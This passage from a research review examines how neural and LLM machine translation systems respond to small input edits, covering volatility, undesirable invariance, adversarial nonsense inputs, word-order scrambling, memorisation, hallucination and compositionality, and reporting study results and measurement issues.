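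The hand labels also give an estimate of how often an edit leads to a real inconsistency, which the earlier studies of commercial systems lack. Across the five kinds of edit, three systems and two directions, between 10 and 23 per cent of the pairs were inconsistent. This is close to Fadaee and Monz's 19 and 26 per cent, although they counted changes in quality and tested much weaker models. It is good evidence that volatility was still common in commercial translation in early 2023, as well as in small research systems.

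### Tests on large language models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Fadaee and Monz's edits, structure-invariant testing or Purity's test on LLM translators, so it is unknown how volatile current systems are by these measures. They make fewer errors overall, so serious changes like the "45-year-old coach" are probably rarer, but they may still translate one of two similar sentences worse than the other.

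The largest related study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), collected 191 rules for comparing outputs, 24 of them for translation, but did not test translation itself. Its roughly 560,000 tests of GPT-4, a Llama 3.1 model and Hermes 2 covered answering questions, judging whether one statement follows from another, classifying sentiment and identifying relations between people or things. On average, 18 per cent of the tests reported a failure, and GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14 per cent.

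False alarms were common here too. Cho and colleagues checked 937 reported failures by hand and gave a "true positive (FP) rate" of around 60 per cent. It is unclear from this label whether 60 per cent of the alarms were right or wrong, but either way at least about 40 per cent were false. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), from the same research group, calls metamorphic testing of language models "surprisingly understudied" and attributes many false alarms to the ambiguity of language.

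The closest evidence for numbers comes from *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tested open language models on ten types of numerical expression in translation between Chinese and English. Large units were especially difficult, with error rates of up to 20 per cent for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands, so a model has to convert them instead of copying the digits. According to *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026), the 2025 study appears to be the only systematic one of how language models translate numbers.

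Tang and colleagues tested whether the number itself was translated correctly, while Fadaee and Monz tested whether the rest of the translation stayed the same when the number changed. Repeating Fadaee and Monz's test on an LLM translator would require an additional control, because language models often choose words partly at random and can translate the same unedited sentence in different ways. Researchers would have to translate each original several times and count only the changes that exceed this normal variation.

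## Edits that change the meaning but not the translation

A system that produced the same German sentence for every input would get a perfect score on Niu and colleagues' consistency measure. Stability tests can't detect undesirable invariance, where the translation stays the same even though the input's meaning has changed, so researchers test for it with edits that alter the meaning. Users are less likely to notice this kind of mistake than one like "45-year-old coach", because the unchanged translation usually reads well and may have been correct for the original sentence.

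### Identical translations of different sentences

*Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (Gupta, He and colleagues, 2020) presents a testing tool based on the assumption that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation. This reverses the idea behind structure-invariant testing, which is that similar sentences should have similar translations. The tool edits a sentence, has a system translate both versions, and reports the pair if the translations are identical.

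The tool can replace a noun, verb, adjective, adverb or possessive pronoun with a word that BERT predicts from the context. It then discards replacements that two online dictionaries list as synonyms of the original word, and those that change the sentence's grammatical structure. The tool can also remove a word or phrase longer than six characters, since removing shorter ones often left the meaning intact.

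Gupta and colleagues tested Google Translate and Bing on the 200 CNN sentences from the earlier work, translating from English into Chinese and Hindi. One sentence said the American South "has emerged as a hub" of car manufacturing because of lower costs and weaker unions. When the tool changed "emerged" to "died", Google's Chinese translation still said that the South had become a hub. Low costs fit growth much better than decline, so Google Translate may have relied more on the familiar context than on the verb.

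An unchanged translation can also reveal an error that was there before the edit. In another sentence, a crisis at the border had become "a near system wide meltdown". Google's Hindi translation described the crisis as "a nearby system" and left out "meltdown", so the translation stayed the same when the tool replaced "meltdown" with "development".

The table shows the results for replaced words, with the politics and business articles combined. A report counted as genuine if the edited sentence was well formed and differed in meaning from the original.

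| System and target language | Pairs reported | Genuine | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google, Chinese | 303 | 182 | 60% |
| Bing, Chinese | 338 | 183 | 54% |
| Google, Hindi | 131 | 84 | 64% |
| Bing, Hindi | 27 | 3 | 11% |

Many false alarms came from edits that hardly changed the meaning, such as writing that cyber threats were "posed at" instead of "aimed at" the heart of democracy. An optional filter discards pairs whose sentence vectors are too similar. It can raise precision to 100 per cent, but leaves only 28 genuine cases.

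With both kinds of edit, the tool found 308 wrong translations by Google and 223 by Bing. The difference comes from Hindi, where it found 95 for Google and 5 for Bing. In Chinese it found 213 and 218. Structure-invariant testing and TransRepair together found only 18 of Google's 213 Chinese errors and 18 of Bing's 218. This suggests that volatility and undesirable invariance mostly affect different sentences, although the tools also used different edits.

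These totals come from about 24,000 replacements for each system and language. In Chinese, both systems missed a real change of meaning in about 0.8 per cent of them. In Hindi, the rates were 0.3 per cent for Google and 0.01 per cent for Bing. Xie and colleagues found real inconsistencies in 10 to 23 per cent of their pairs. On this evidence, commercial systems of the early 2020s were much more likely to change a translation too much after an edit than to leave it wrongly unchanged.

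Gupta and colleagues' tool misses every case in which the translation changes but still fails to convey the edit, so the comparison is not quite fair. *SemMT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a housing report. Google translated a phrase about households "not containing only young people" into Chinese as households containing only young people, which reverses the meaning. When Cao and colleagues removed "not" from the English, Google produced a differently worded translation, so a test for identical outputs would have missed the error.

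Cao and colleagues instead translate an English sentence into Chinese and back, convert the quantities and logical relations in both English versions into formal patterns, and compare the patterns. They report that this method found 213 errors in Google Translate, compared with 173 for other measures of similarity. It covers only sentences that contain certain quantities or logical relations, which made up about one in six of the 3.8 million sentences they examined.

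Tests that remove words are also hard to score, because a system may guess what is missing. When Gupta and colleagues' tool reduced "the European Union" to "Union" in a sentence about tariffs, Google still wrote "European Union" in Chinese, and the researchers counted this as an error. When the tool reduced "Three months later" to "Three later", the Chinese still contained "months", but they counted the tool's report as a false alarm. One could argue for the opposite verdicts, since "Union" in an article about tariffs can hardly mean anything but the European Union, whereas "three later" could just as well refer to years. Anyone testing with damaged sentences has to decide when a system should repair the source and when it should translate what is there.

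### Searching for edits that have no effect

*Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs* (Chaturvedi, KP and Garain, 2019) describes edits that did much more damage. The researchers tried to replace as many words as possible without changing the translation, whether or not the result made sense. They trained Transformers and recurrent networks on between 168,000 and 192,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, then attacked translations of 500 test sentences from English into German and French.

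Their search uses the model's own gradients, which measure how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in each part of the input. Let $L$ be the loss on the translation that the model originally produced, and $e_i$ the vector of the token at position $i$. The search begins at the position $r$ where the gradient is smallest:

$$r=\arg\min_i \lVert\nabla_{e_i}L\rVert_2$$

The search starts at the position with the smallest gradient, where small changes to the token affect the old translation least. It temporarily replaces that token with a weighted mixture of nearly 10,000 English words, adjusts the weights over as many as 1,000 steps to make the old translation more probable, and then chooses the word with the largest weight. It keeps this replacement only if the loss stays low enough. It then moves on to the position with the next smallest gradient, and goes through the whole sentence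 up to five times.

| Model and target language | Average share of tokens replaced | Translation identical |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transformer, German | 41% | 61.6% |
| Transformer, French | 36% | 64.8% |
| Recurrent network, German | 58% | 67.8% |
| Recurrent network, French | 61% | 70.8% |

For example, the German Transformer translated both "Is it something about the light?" and "Is Bald passage about the light?" as *Geht es um das Licht?* It also gave the same translation for "the whole is literally more than the sum of its parts" and "Small the whole is bucks more than number sum Von His parts rank". In both cases, enough of the original remained in the edited version for a reader to guess it, particularly in the second, where the original is a well-known saying.

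Two different sentences can correctly have the same translation. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that "He is playing guitar" and "She plays guitar" would be translated identically into a language without gendered pronouns or a continuous tense. To check for this, they had their other models translate the same pairs of sentences. The German Transformer under attack produced translations before and after the edits with a BLEU similarity of 89. The similarity was only 21 when a recurrent network translated the same pairs into German, so the German language does not explain why the Transformer's translations barely changed. But this also means that the replacements exploited the parameters of one particular model, since the translations from other models trained on the same talks did change.

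### Whether nonsense is a fair test

Chaturvedi and colleagues defend using nonsense by arguing that users will lose trust in a system that translates two completely different sentences identically. They conclude that state-of-the-art systems "are unable to capture the semantics of the source language", but the experiment does not support such a broad claim.

One problem is that a nonsensical sentence has no correct translation. Nobody can say what the German for "Is Bald passage about the light?" should be, so it is hard to call any output a mistranslation. A human translator who had to produce something might also write *Geht es um das Licht?*

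Some attacks don't remove the original meaning. The supplementary material for *Ignorance is Bliss* (Chaturvedi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2022) lists one that changed "First, the West is rapidly losing its influence in the world" to "One; default western are quickly loses his impact towel searching worldwide". Most of the new words are close in meaning to the old ones, and the German translation stayed the same. In a test of spelling errors or bad grammar, researchers would count the unchanged translation as a success.

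In other cases, the translation fits the edited sentence better than the original one. A model translated "To tempt us to act differently" into French as *Pour nous permettre d'agir*, meaning "to allow us to act". The attack replaced "tempt" with "enabling", and the French stayed the same. Like the border "meltdown" example, this one shows an error in the original translation rather than a failure to react to the edit.

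The success rate is also weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the search tries thousands of words at each position and has full access to the model's parameters. The result shows that sentences with this effect exist for most inputs, which is unsurprising given how many strings of English words there are. Gupta and colleagues found much lower rates using single edits that mostly left natural sentences, and their rates are a better guide to what a user might encounter.

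Still, the attack reveals a real problem. A user who pastes in badly scanned or garbled text may get a fluent German sentence with no sign that much of the source made no sense. A fluent translation is therefore poor evidence that the system derived a clear meaning from the source.

### Scrambled word order

In English, word order shows who did what to whom. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, but the second describes a much rarer event. A system that relies on familiar combinations of words might translate both sentences as if they were the first. In *Sometimes We Want Translationese*, Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021) use this example to argue that translation systems should be faithful to unusual input as well as robust to mistakes. They also mention poets, who change word order for effect, and language learners, who might want to see their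 own errors in the translation.

They tested OPUS models, which are Transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers, on translation from English into seven languages. They rearranged the words of each source sentence in 16 ways without adding or removing any:

- **Four random reorderings** shuffle the whole sentence, shuffle only its first or second half, or reverse it.
- **Eight reorderings by word type** include swapping nouns with one another, exchanging nouns with nearby verbs, shuffling words such as "the" and "of", and moving a verb to the start.
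- **Four reorderings by grammatical structure** rearrange the tree of relations between the words. One of them turns "Tom said he couldn't find a decent place to live" into "live to place a decent find he could n't said Tom".

Let $\psi$ be a reordering, $T$ the translation system, $x$ a source sentence and $y$ its reference translation. The two measures are averages over $N$ sentences:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{1}{N}\sum \mathrm{BLEU}\big(y,\;T(\psi(x))\big)$$

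$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{1}{N}\sum \mathrm{BLEU}\big(\psi(y),\;T(\psi(x))\big)$$

Robustness measures how closely the translation of the scrambled sentence resembles the normal reference, and faithfulness measures how closely it resembles a reference scrambled by the same rule. Unlike Niu and colleagues' ratio, this robustness score is not adjusted for the quality of the clean translation, so a generally better system will tend to score higher.

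Robustness was higher than faithfulness for all 16 reorderings and all seven languages. For example, the Italian model received "What this do you morning did?" and produced exactly the reference translation of "What did you do this morning?" The models were best at restoring the usual sentence when only function words had moved, and they did better with short sentences. Reversing a sentence produced some of the most faithful translations.

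The faithfulness measure, however, makes this result almost inevitable. If a program randomly shuffles an English sentence and its German reference separately, the two new orders are unrelated, so even a perfectly literal translator would get a low score. A rule that isn't random may still have different effects in the two languages. Swapping the nouns in the Russian sentence *sobaka ukusila muzhchinu* ("the dog bit the man") gives *muzhchinu ukusila sobaka*, which still means that the dog bit the man, because the noun endings show who bit whom. The same swap in English gives "the man bit the dog", so the measure would give a high score to a wrong translation.

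The robustness results are easier to interpret, since they show that the models often recovered a normal sentence from a scrambled one. Most users would want this for an input like "What this do you morning did?" The experiment does not show how often the models would turn "the man bit the dog" into "the dog bit the man", because most of the reorderings produced ungrammatical sentences with no clear meaning. To measure that, researchers would have to test only grammatical swaps and have people judge who does what in the translations.

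One of Parthasarathi and colleagues' examples suggests that a familiar text can override the source. The Bible verse "Don't be overcome by evil, but overcome evil with good" became "Do n't overcome overcome by evil, but be evil with good". The Japanese model's output for the scrambled verse matched the reference translation completely, while its output for the correct English had a BLEU score of only 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model can hardly have worked out the exact published wording from the scrambled English, so it had probably seen that wording in training.

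### Translations learned by heart

A network has memorised a training example if it can reproduce the translation but could not have produced it from general patterns alone. To detect this in practice, Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, shortened the source sentences of training pairs. They counted a pair as memorised if the network still produced the exact training translation when given no more than the first three-quarters of the source.

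They applied this test to a large Transformer trained on 48.2 million English–German pairs. Of the roughly 208,000 training pairs they examined, the network had memorised 520, or 0.25 per cent. The rate was 0.17 per cent for pairs that occurred once and 0.32 per cent for pairs that occurred twice. Even at the lower rate, the whole corpus would contain about 80,000 memorised pairs.

The training data paired one of the memorised sources, "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", with *Warum in Peru studieren?* ("Why study in Peru?"), which omits the Spanish courses. When Raunak and Menezes changed the ending to "University Courses", "Short Courses" or "Summer Courses", the network still wrote the same German. But when the source began with "You study in Peru?", the network translated the ending too, as *Spanischkurse*.

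The pattern was similar across the memorised sentences. When Raunak and Menezes used BERT to replace one word at a time, the translation stayed exactly the same after 52 per cent of replacements in the last part of the sentence, 17 per cent in the earlier part, and 8 per cent at the first word. They suggest that the opening words trigger the memorised translation. Gupta and colleagues made similar replacements in news sentences, and even for Chinese only about 1 per cent left the translation unchanged, including false alarms. Memorised sentences are rare, but edits to them are far more likely to leave the translation unchanged.

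In the Peru example, however, *Warum in Peru studieren?* is the correct translation of "Why study in Peru?", so the network did not have to complete anything from memory. It had learned from a faulty training pair to leave out whatever followed. The same is true of "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy", which the training data paired with a German translation that omits Italy. The test tends to find pairs like these because a translation that omits the end of the source is easy to produce from the beginning alone. Raunak and Menezes report that most of the memorised pairs were of low quality.

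These errors have a clearer cause than most others in research on fragile translation, because the wrong output appears word for word in the training data. Raunak and Menezes entered some of the memorised sources into Google Translate and Bing, and in some cases those systems produced the same faulty translation. Systems trained on the same faulty web pages can share these errors even if their parameters have little in common. Chaturvedi and colleagues' nonsense sentences, in contrast, worked mainly on the model they were made for.

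### Which examples a network memorises

Shortening the source can't detect every kind of memorisation, since some translations depend on the whole sentence. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, measured how much a network's success on a sentence pair depends on having trained on that pair. For each of five target languages, they trained 40 Transformers, each on a different random half of a million sentence pairs. Every pair was therefore in the training data of about 20 models and absent from that of the others. The memorisation score is the difference between the average probabilities that the two groups gave to the translation $y$ of a source $x$:

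$$\mathrm{CM}(x,y)=p_{\text{seen}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{unseen}}(y\mid x)$$

The probabilities are averages per token, so that long sentences do not automatically score lower. If the models that trained on a pair give each token of the translation a probability of 0.8 and the other models give it 0.2, the score is 0.6, and the translation depends heavily on that example. If both groups give it 0.8, the score is zero, because the other training sentences were enough to learn the translation.

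Translations with rare words had higher memorisation scores (the rank correlation between the score and the frequency of the rarest word was −0.46). So did pairs with words that the vocabulary splits into many pieces and, to a lesser extent, long sentences. The result for rare words is the most important for understanding how training contexts shape meaning, because when a word occurs only a few times, a network may learn to produce it in those exact sentences but not in others.

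The networks were better at memorising slightly wrong translations than the worst ones. In one of the worst pairs, "She's not a child anymore" appeared with a German sentence meaning "You spoiled the child, Matthew". The networks still gave such translations low probabilities after 100 passes through the training data. Among 250 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, translations that left something out were easier to memorise than translations that added something. One Dutch translation omitted the words "had our little adventure" from a sentence about Alaska. Models that had trained on this pair gave the translation's tokens an average probability of 0.80, compared with 0.22 from models that had not.

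This fits the example about Peru. When a translation leaves out part of the source, the rest of the source still supports every word in it, so the network only has to learn what to skip. To learn from a translation with extra content, the network has to produce words that have no basis in the source. If omissions are easier to learn, a network trained on faulty pairs will learn to ignore parts of a sentence more readily than to invent new ones.

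Removing memorised examples from the training data would not solve the problem. Dankers and colleagues deleted groups of sentence pairs with different memorisation scores and trained new English–Dutch models on the rest. Deleting pairs with high scores generally harmed translation quality the most. These pairs contain a greater variety of word sequences, and without them the models gave even lower probabilities to unlikely words. A network needs examples of rare words to translate them, even if it memorises some of those examples.

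### Hallucination after one inserted word

A hallucination in machine translation is an output with little or no relation to the source. In 2018, Lee and colleagues introduced a test that inserts a single token into a sentence to see whether the model hallucinates. Dankers and colleagues used a version with more than 300 different tokens, including common words, rare words and punctuation marks, each inserted at four positions. They recorded a hallucination if the BLEU score fell below 1 out of 100, which means that the output shared almost nothing with the reference. Their measure is the share of sentences for which at least one insertion causes a hallucination. Because each sentence is tested with over 1,200 insertions, the measure shows whether a model can hallucinate rather than how often it does.

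In this failure, a tiny edit changes the entire output, which is the reverse of undesirable invariance, but memorisation seems to play a part in both. In 2021, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt reported that hallucinations were more common when a model translated training sentences with high memorisation scores. Dankers and colleagues confirmed this for models that had trained on those sentences, but found no such link for models that had not. This makes it unlikely that the sentences were simply difficult, because difficult sentences should have caused trouble for both groups of models.

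A plausible explanation is that the network learns to produce a memorised translation from a very specific input. If an edit leaves the important part of that input intact, as with the opening words about Peru, the whole translation stays the same. If the edit disturbs the important part, the network has no general pattern to use instead and may produce something unrelated. The evidence is indirect, because the two effects come from separate experiments that define memorisation differently. Raunak and Menezes note that, in language models, the definition based on shortening the input tends to pick out text that follows a template, while the one based on comparing models tends to pick out rare text.

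Training on pairs that models tend to memorise made them more prone to hallucinate on those pairs, but seemed to make them less prone to hallucinate elsewhere. Dankers and colleagues predicted memorisation scores for 30 million English–Dutch pairs from features such as length and word frequency. They then trained models on about a million pairs with high predicted scores. These models hallucinated less often in the test than models trained on random pairs. The experiment was small, with three training runs for each selection, but it is another reason not to treat memorised examples simply as bad data.

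All of these experiments used dedicated translation systems, and Dankers and colleagues trained theirs on only about a million sentence pairs, so the rates do not apply to LLM translators. Dankers and colleagues cite findings that larger language models memorise more of their training text and also perform better. LLM translators could therefore make these errors more or less often. A model trained on much of the web has memorised more fixed phrases that it might produce in the wrong place, but its training data also contains the same openings with many different endings, which should make it less likely to complete a phrase from its opening alone. Tencent's finding that faithfulness was the main remaining source of error in its 2026 models shows that the general problem persists, but not that memorisation causes it.

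### Stability without indifference

Systems become more stable when developers train them to give the same translation for different versions of a sentence, but they may also learn to ignore differences that matter. For example, swapping two inner letters turns "martial" into "marital". A network that learns to translate "marital law" as if it were "martial law" will correct a plausible typing error but mistranslate a text about divorce. It can only infer which word the writer meant from the rest of the sentence, and in an unusual sentence that context may suggest the wrong one.

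Two earlier results give some evidence of this danger. Michel and colleagues found that training on unrestricted word replacements made translations of clean text worse, and Sun and colleagues found that training against wrong idiom explanations made correct ones less useful. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that models were more robust to scrambling on sentences they translated well in the usual order. They suggest that the training data or network design pushes translations toward the usual sentence. However, their finding is only a correlation, and it would also arise if some sentences were easy to translate in any order.

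In a 2022 paper, Chaturvedi and colleagues tried two defences against the opposite failure. In the first, they trained a Transformer to translate a damaged sentence differently from the original. In the second, they trained it to respond to damaged sentences with a standard sentence, *Dieser Satz ist nicht korrekt* ("This sentence is not correct"), or its French equivalent. The table shows how often attacks still left the translation unchanged.

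| Training | German | French |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| To change the translation | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| To reject the sentence | 27.2% | 37.0% |

Rejection worked much better, probably because it is easier to learn. A model can learn one fixed response to anything that looks wrong, but nonsense has no correct translation from which the model could learn how its output should change. But rejection has a drawback that the attack success rate doesn't measure. The French model rejected "anymore exception another stuff arrived in the similar meanwhile", a damaged version of "Now one other thing happened around this same time", although a reader can still guess much of the meaning. A system that rejects such sentences might also reject a message from someone who writes poor English, which Belinkov and Bisk would have counted as a failure.

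More targeted repairs seem less likely to have this effect. Raunak and Menezes found that adding an exclamation mark to the start of a memorised sentence often stopped the network from producing the memorised translation. With the mark, it translated "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" in full, as *Viktor Emanuel II von Italien*. Using the best of the five symbols they tried, they got new translations for 339 of the 520 memorised sentences, and an automatic quality score for these sentences rose from 55 to 84. They then trained the network further on the new translations and 10,000 ordinary pairs. After this training, the network scored 69 on the same sentences without the exclamation mark, and its BLEU score on a standard test rose slightly, from 32.9 to 33.5.

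Gupta and colleagues repaired their own English–Chinese Transformer the same way He and colleagues had in the Purity study. The model then translated all 26 corrected sentences properly, and its BLEU score on other text did not change. But Gupta and colleagues, like Raunak and Menezes, measured the improvement on the corrected sentences, so their results do not show that the models would handle new edits properly.

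BLEU on ordinary text can't show this either, because the test sets rarely contain two sentences that differ in one important word. A better test would take one sentence and make both an edit that preserves its meaning and an edit that changes it. For "The drug is not safe for children", a system should give the same translation when "safe" becomes "saef" and a different one when "not" becomes "now". A defence that improves only one of these results may just have made the system more or less sensitive to every edit.

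## Does unstable translation show a failure to combine meanings?

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" should also understand "Mary loves John". Fadaee and Monz take this example from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. It illustrates compositionality, the principle that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Fadaee and Monz connect volatility with a lack of this ability:

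1. A system that combines meanings translates "Mary is 10 years old" and "Mary is 11 years old" in the same way, apart from the number.
2. Translation models often translate such pairs differently.
3. Therefore, these models do not combine meanings.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Fadaee and Monz vary in how firmly they hold it. They first "argue" that volatility is a side effect of models not being compositional, then only "suspect" a connection, and note that they did not study compositionality itself.

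Their own edits support the claim that models treat such pairs differently, since 13 to 18 per cent of the translations had major changes. But a system that combines meanings might not always translate both sentences alike. Consistent translation would also be weak evidence that a system combines meanings, because a program that had stored the pattern "[name] is [number] years old" with its German equivalent would pass this test without being able to combine meanings in any other sentence.

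### Equally good translations

Compositionality is about meaning, but the test compares wordings, and one meaning can usually be worded in several ways. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) list some of the reasons, including that a sentence can be active or passive, words like "the" are sometimes optional, and translations can be more or less literal. When they drew 10,000 random translations of each sentence from an English–French network, these accounted for only 24.9 per cent of the total probability, and the five candidates from an ordinary beam search accounted for 14.6 per cent. Even the best translation of a typical sentence therefore has a low probability, and others may be almost as probable.

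Suppose a model translates "Mary's father gave her a bicycle when she was 10" into German, and then translates the same sentence with "11" instead of "10". Two German word orders are equally correct. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| German translation | With "10" | With "11" |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Marys Vater schenkte ihr ein Fahrrad, als sie 10/11 war* | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| *Als Mary 10/11 war, schenkte ihr Vater ihr ein Fahrrad* | 0.12 | 0.13 |
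| All other translations together | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The edit moves one percentage point of probability from one candidate to the other, and the order of almost the whole sentence changes. If the candidates had started at 0.40 and 0.05, the same shift would not have changed the translation. The size of a change in the output is therefore a poor measure of how much the edit affected the model. A large effect can also leave the translation unchanged, for example if the leading candidate fell from 0.40 to 0.15 but stayed ahead.

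The same arithmetic applies when one candidate is wrong. If one translation contained "relieved" and the other "easier", a shift of one point could turn a correct translation into an error. The near-tie would explain why such a small edit had this effect, but not why the model gave the wrong translation almost the same probability as the right one.

Near-ties occur in real models, and the most probable word can change even when the input stays the same. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order varies with the hardware and with how many requests the computer processes at once. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, gave language models the same questions on different hardware setups and always took the most probable token. In one case, "know" had a probability of 49.75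 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another setup, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, and the answer continued differently. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation.

The AI company Thinking Machines found the same effect in a much larger model (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). Its researchers sent a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. Rounding probably had little to do with Fadaee and Monz's results, because changing a word affects the scores far more than rounding does. For the same reason, if rounding can tip a near-tie, so can changing "10" to "11".

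### How much variation is normal

Retraining a model can change most of its translations even when nobody edits the source. Hsu, Currey and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, trained the same Transformer twice on 143 million English–German sentence pairs, changing only the random starting values of its parameters. The two models gave identical translations for only 14 per cent of test sentences. For English–Japanese, with less training data, they did so for 2 per cent.

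Many of these differences affected quality. Two professional annotators agreed that the second model's translation was worse than the first's for 18 per cent of the English–German sentences. This figure is an average over both orderings of the models, so the annotators must have agreed on a difference in quality for about 36 per cent of the sentences. Fadaee and Monz found such differences for 19 to 26 per cent of their edited pairs, though their annotators used a different method to judge quality.

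Unlike an edit, which changes no parameters, retraining changes all of them, so its effect can't be used to predict how much variation an edit will cause. It does show that the training data often don't determine which translation a model will choose. One reason seems to be that human translators express the same thing in different ways. Hsu and colleagues had a first model translate its own training sentences, then trained new models on a mixture of these translations and the human ones. Machine translations are more uniform, and the new models were more stable. The share of identical English–German translations doubled to 28 per cent, and the share that both annotators considered worse fell from 18 to 7 per cent. The share considered worse also fell for Russian, but not for Japanese.

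The new models also translated misspelled sentences more consistently. They learned from the output of a model with the same design and training data, so they are unlikely to have become much better at combining meanings. The improvement therefore suggests that part of the instability came from competition between different wordings in the training data.

Human translators vary too. Ott and colleagues had ten people translate each of 500 English sentences into German. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) compared these translations with ones sampled at random from an OPUS model, and found that the model's translations generally varied less than the human ones. The human variation doesn't show that human translators can't combine meanings. But it was variation between different people. A closer parallel to Fadaee and Monz's test would have one person translate both versions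 of a sentence, with enough time in between to forget the first.

### Local and global composition

Whether a system should translate the two sentences about Mary alike also depends on what compositionality means. *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, 2021) distinguishes two versions. In local composition, a phrase means the same thing wherever it occurs, just as 3 + 5 is always 8. In global composition, the rest of the sentence can help determine what the parts mean.

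Local composition would guarantee that changing a number affects only that number's translation. But a strictly local translator could not use "bananas" to tell that "dates" are fruit in "She hated bananas and she liked dates", or use the year in the sentence about the hot spring of 1988. Global composition allows for these cases, but then an edit anywhere in a sentence could in principle affect the translation of any other part. Good translation needs both kinds of composition and some way of telling when the context matters.

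Dankers and colleagues tested how local real models are by training English–Dutch Transformers on 1.1, 8.6 and 69 million sentence pairs, five times at each size. To test systematicity (using known parts in new combinations), they either replaced a noun in a sentence, or joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed the same. To test substitutivity (replacing a word with a synonym), they swapped British and American words, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant". The table shows how often the part of the translation that should have stayed the same did. The template sentences are simple, like "The poet criticises the king", and the natural ones come from the training corpus.

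| Change | Sentences compared | 1.1 million | 8.6 million | 69 million |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Subject noun replaced | Template | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| One noun changed before "and" | Template | 81% | 90% | 92% |
| One noun changed before "and" | Natural | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Whole sentence before "and" replaced | Natural | 25% | 39% | 47% |
| British and American words swapped | Natural | 37% | 52% | 63% |

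Even with the largest training set, the models' translations were far from local. When a word was replaced with a synonym, most of the inconsistencies were in the translation of the rest of the sentence, not of the synonym itself.

The models let irrelevant context affect how they translated ordinary phrases, but they also made the opposite mistake of translating some idioms word for word. In a test of overgeneralisation (applying a general rule to an exception) with 20 English idioms, they went through a phase of literal translation before learning the idiomatic meaning. Models trained on less data more often kept the literal version.

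Consistency mostly improved with more training data. Dankers and colleagues consider this unfavourable, since combining known parts is supposed to help a learner who has seen only a few examples. The improvement also counts against the idea that inconsistency merely reflects the variety of natural language. If it did, a model trained on more data should have been less consistent, because it should capture that variety better.

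### Changes that are plain errors

Equally good translations explain only some of the changes. Dankers and colleagues examined a sample of the inconsistent pairs by hand. In the joined sentences, 38 per cent of the changes were rephrasings, 6 per cent were differences in formatting such as commas, and 16 per cent came from ambiguities in the English. For example, "director" was translated as the head of a company in one version and as a film director in the other.

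The remaining 40 per cent were errors that appeared in only one of the two translations. "Poets" became *dichters* (poets) in one and *potten* (pots) in the other. In a sentence about a king who eats a doughnut, the model sometimes translated the spelling "donut" as *ezel* (donkey). The model translated the same word correctly in the other translation of each pair, so missing vocabulary does not explain these errors.

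As the training data grew from 1.1 million to 69 million sentence pairs, the share of changes that were errors fell from 59 to 27 per cent, so most of the remaining changes were harmless. Combined with the consistency scores, these shares imply that roughly 28 per cent of the joined sentences had an error in one translation that was missing from the other with the least data, and roughly 8 per cent with the most.

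Some of the test sentences were strange, which may have raised these rates. In one, the women wish that the painters walk consciously, "and every 2CV or Dyane can basically be used as a donor". Some of the ambiguities arose only because the researchers joined two unrelated sentences. In "The friend wishes that the lawyers scream, and the victims…", the part after "and" could be another of the friend's wishes.

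### New combinations of familiar words

Li, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*, tested more directly how well models combine meanings. They give an example from a popular online translator, which in January 2021 correctly translated "James breaks his promise" into Chinese but gave a translation of "Taylor breaks his promise" that meant "Taylor keeps his promise".

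Their dataset, CoGnition, has about 216,000 English–Chinese sentence pairs from simple stories, using only the 2,000 most common words. From these words they built 2,160 phrases, such as "the smart lawyer" and "the dirty car he liked", and put each into five sentence frames taken from the training data. Fewer than 1 per cent of the phrases occurred in training, but the Transformer they tested had seen all their parts many times. Translators judged whether it had translated the phrase correctly, ignoring the rest of the sentence, and did not count a harmless rephrasing as an error.

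The Transformer mistranslated 27.3 per cent of phrase occurrences, and 61.6 per cent of the phrases were wrong in at least one of their five sentences. If the surrounding sentence made no difference, these two figures would be the same. If each translation failed independently, the second figure would be about 80 per cent. So some phrases were harder than others, but the same phrase was often translated correctly in one sentence and incorrectly in another.

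The error rate depended little on how often the individual words occurred in training, but a lot on the structure of the phrase. It was 4.5 per cent for phrases consisting of a word like "the" and a noun, and 36.6 per cent for the longest phrases. Adding an adjective raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points, but adding a modifier such as "he liked" raised it by nearly 20. Chinese puts this modifier before the noun, so the network had to recognise which noun it belonged to and move it. The network often did not, which is a failure to combine parts whose meanings it had learned.

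Phrases that occurred more than ten times in training had no errors. This fits the idea that networks memorise whole spans of several words. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) discusses such memorisation as a possible obstacle to combining words in new ways. But only about 20 of the phrases occurred in training at all, so the comparison is based on few examples.

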